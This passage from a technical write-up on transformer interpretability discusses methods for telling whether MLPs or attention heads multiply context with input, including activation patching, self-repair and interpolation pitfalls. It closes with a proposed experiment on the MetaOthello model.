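| ReLU pair | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attention | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Clipping, then a gated pair | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both neuron pairs multiply the context by the input and still give a straight line between −1 and 1, so a straight line does not show that the model only adds. The ReLU pair's threshold appears only outside the normal range. A sharp change is not enough to conclude that attention is responsible, because the clipped MLP changes more abruptly than the attention head.

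Activation plateaus, which are flat regions with a sudden change between them, can appear in GPT-2 Large when the last token's activation is moved gradually from one prompt's value to another's. They remain when the attention outputs are held constant but disappear when the MLP outputs are held constant, and they become sharper as the change passes through more layers. A threshold in the final answer may therefore come from many layers that are not involved in the switch. Repeating the interpolation with attention patterns fixed, and again with MLP gates fixed, shows which components create the threshold.

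The path between two activations can also cause problems, because the vector's length can change along it. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is about 30% shorter than either, so layer normalisation will magnify it. Changing only the component along the context direction disturbs the activation less than moving the whole vector.

### When MLPs and attention work together

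In the mixed circuit, the MLP only computes which rule applies, and the attention head combines that rule with x. Either fixing the attention pattern or replacing the MLP removes the contrast, so neither result alone shows that the component being changed combines the rule with x.

Crossing the two patches shows the order. In the table, the base run uses the standard rule with x = +1, and the patched activations come from a swapped-rule run with the same input. The table compares the mixed circuit with one in which a head finds the current rule and an MLP then multiplies it by x.

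| Taken from the swapped-rule run | MLP, then attention | Attention, then MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 1 |
| MLP output, with the pattern free to change | −0.96 | −1 |
| MLP output, with the pattern fixed | 0.96 | −1 |
| Pattern, with the MLP output fixed | −0.96 | 1 |

The same approach separates a component's direct effect from its indirect effects. Removing the layer-4 MLP from the Othello model also changes the input to head 5 in layer 5. If the researcher removes the MLP but holds head 5's output at its value from the intact run, the remaining damage comes through routes other than head 5.

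Networks can also compensate for missing components, which is known as self-repair. Suppose one component supplies x·c, and a later one outputs zero unless the first is missing, in which case it supplies 0.9x·c. Removing the first component lowers the contrast only from 4 to 3.6, which makes that component seem unimportant. Removing it while holding the later component's output at zero lowers the contrast to zero.

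Patching more components can have less effect than patching a few. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patching all the attention heads in layers 32 to 43 produced 9% of the full change in score, while patching a selected group of ten heads produced 58%.

A patch may change the answer by creating an activation that the model never produces by itself. Crossing the inputs with the contexts helps detect this, because every combination then has a real prompt for comparison. If a patch gives the number 7 the swapped rule, the patched activation should resemble the one from a real prompt with 7 and the swapped rule. A large distance suggests that the patch changed something else. It also helps to check that "dog" and "cat" remain the likely answers.

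Results from one trained model may not apply to another. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models, using the same starting weights and inputs within each pair. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, and the other also learned from every intermediate step. They then fitted a linear map to make each model advance two steps. This worked 50.5% of the time in the models trained only on final answers and 13.2% of the time in the others. A study of mechanisms therefore needs several training runs and should report each result separately, because the average may not match any of them.

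### Changes to the input or to the readout

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways for context to change a response. It can change how the network encodes the input, or it can change which part of that encoding affects the answer. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the Selection Mechanisms in Context-Dependent Computation through Low-Rank Neural Network Modeling*, call these input modulation and selection vector modulation. If I is the encoded input and r is the direction that the network reads out, the input's effect is I·r. Its change between contexts is

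Δ(I·r) = ΔI·r̄ + Ī·Δr

where Δ means the difference between the contexts and a bar means their average. In a one-dimensional version of the two-rule task with x = +1, I·r has to change from −1 to 1. If the encoded input reverses and r stays at 1, the first term is 2 and the second is zero. If I stays at 1 and the readout reverses, the first is zero and the second is 2.

Standard analyses of average activity can't reliably separate these cases. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with pure input modulation can still represent an irrelevant input clearly, in directions that the readout ignores. Decoding x under both rules therefore doesn't prove that the context acts on the readout.

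In a transformer, which mechanism applies depends on the layer. Before an MLP that computes x·c, the encoding of x is the same under both rules, and later layers process it differently. After that MLP, the encoding itself differs between the rules. Researchers can find the boundary by swapping the activations that encode the input between contexts, one layer at a time, while the rest of the network keeps the original rule. The model's output starts to reverse once the encoding depends on the context.

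A context can reverse a network's answer without switching any neuron off completely. *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps* (Salinas, 2004) models a task in which an animal looks towards a target at x in one context and towards −x in the other. Suppose one neuron outputs x under the standard rule and x/2 under the swapped rule, and a second does the reverse. Twice the first minus twice the second is x under the standard rule and −x under the swapped rule. The answer reverses even though each neuron's response changes only by a factor of two, so a search that keeps only neurons with large changes could miss such a switch. The drawback is that the weights are twice as large as they would be if each neuron switched off completely, which doubles the effect of any independent noise in the neurons.

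### Measuring false positives with planted mechanisms

Before applying these tests to a language model, researchers should try them on small models whose mechanism they know. Zhang and colleagues built a recurrent network by hand to use only selection vector modulation, which let them check their analysis against a known answer. The four models at the start of this section, along with a version that encodes the context as s and s·c, could serve the same purpose for transformers.

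Hand-built models are too clean to be a fair test by themselves. Rotating their activations, mixing them with unrelated signals and adding noise would make them more realistic. Someone who doesn't know which mechanism each model contains would then run all the tests. The most useful result is how often a test falsely detects multiplication in a model that only adds. If there are no false detections in 60 additive models, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

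Small trained models would provide a harder check. The researcher can rule out some mechanisms in advance through the architecture, without setting the weights by hand. A transformer without MLP layers cannot use MLP gates, and one that must spread its attention evenly cannot use attention to select by context.

### A proposed study of MetaOthello

MetaOthello is a good place to apply the full protocol, because Chawla and colleagues have released their models, probes and code. The experiment proposed below would test whether the layer-4 MLP combines the game with the board in the model trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, and what head 5 in layer 5 contributes.

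In this model, the average owner of a disc can be written in the same form as the two-rule task. For a disc whose owner differs between the games, let x be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move under Classic and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let c = 2w − 1, where w is the probability of Classic. The average owner equals x·c. Discs with the same owner in both games serve as controls.

Chawla and colleagues' results hint at an interaction. They measured how far the layer-4 MLP's output points towards a disputed disc's true owner and away from its owner in the other game. The average was 2.19 for sequences legal only in Classic and 2.14 for those legal only in NoMidFlip. Suppose the MLP's contribution to ownership were additive, a·x + k·c + d, where x is the disc's owner in Classic (+1 or −1) and c is the game. If both values of x were equally common, the averages would be a and −a,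 so they could not both be positive. If one value were more common, an additive layer could produce this result. Reporting the averages separately for all four combinations of x and game would test whether the layer is additive.

The study would have six steps:

1. Collect ambiguous sequences with disputed discs. Match those with x = +1 and x = −1 by square and move number. Both values can occur with the same player to move, because x depends on which player trapped the disc.
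2. Predict the layer-4 MLP's contribution to ownership from x, c and x·c on new sequences. Repeat this after layer 5, and for the scores of moves that depend on the disputed disc.
3. Replace the layer-4 and layer-5 MLPs with affine fits, one at a time, then add the product of the game and ownership readings. Fit each replacement to both games together.
4. Run the same sequence twice, steering it towards Classic and then towards NoMidFlip before layer 5. Swap head 5's pattern between the runs, then its values.
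5. Cross patches of the layer-4 MLP's output with patches of head 5's pattern, and repeat with later components fixed to check for self-repair.
6. Vary the steering strength gradually and record the scores separately for each value of x.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The x·c term appears in the layer-4 MLP's output, and an affine fit removes it | That MLP combines the game with the board |
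| The term appears only after the layer-5 MLP | Layer 4 passes on separate signals, which layer 5 combines |
| Swapping head 5's pattern reverses the preference between the games' moves | The game affects where the head reads |
| Swapping only its values does so | The head passes on information that earlier layers have already changed |

Step 4 may produce only a small effect. Chawla and colleagues got their largest shifts by steering all three parts of the circuit together, and steering head 5 alone had a weaker effect. The control should be the layer-5 head with the next-largest effect. Removing that head changed the game signal by only −0.17, about a tenth as much as removing head 5.

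Running the analysis on the model trained only on Classic would show how often it finds a switch where none should exist. The released mixed model comes from a single training run, so the researchers would also have to train several more with the public code. If the interaction occurred in an MLP in one run and in an attention head in another, the training data alone would not determine which mechanism a transformer learns.
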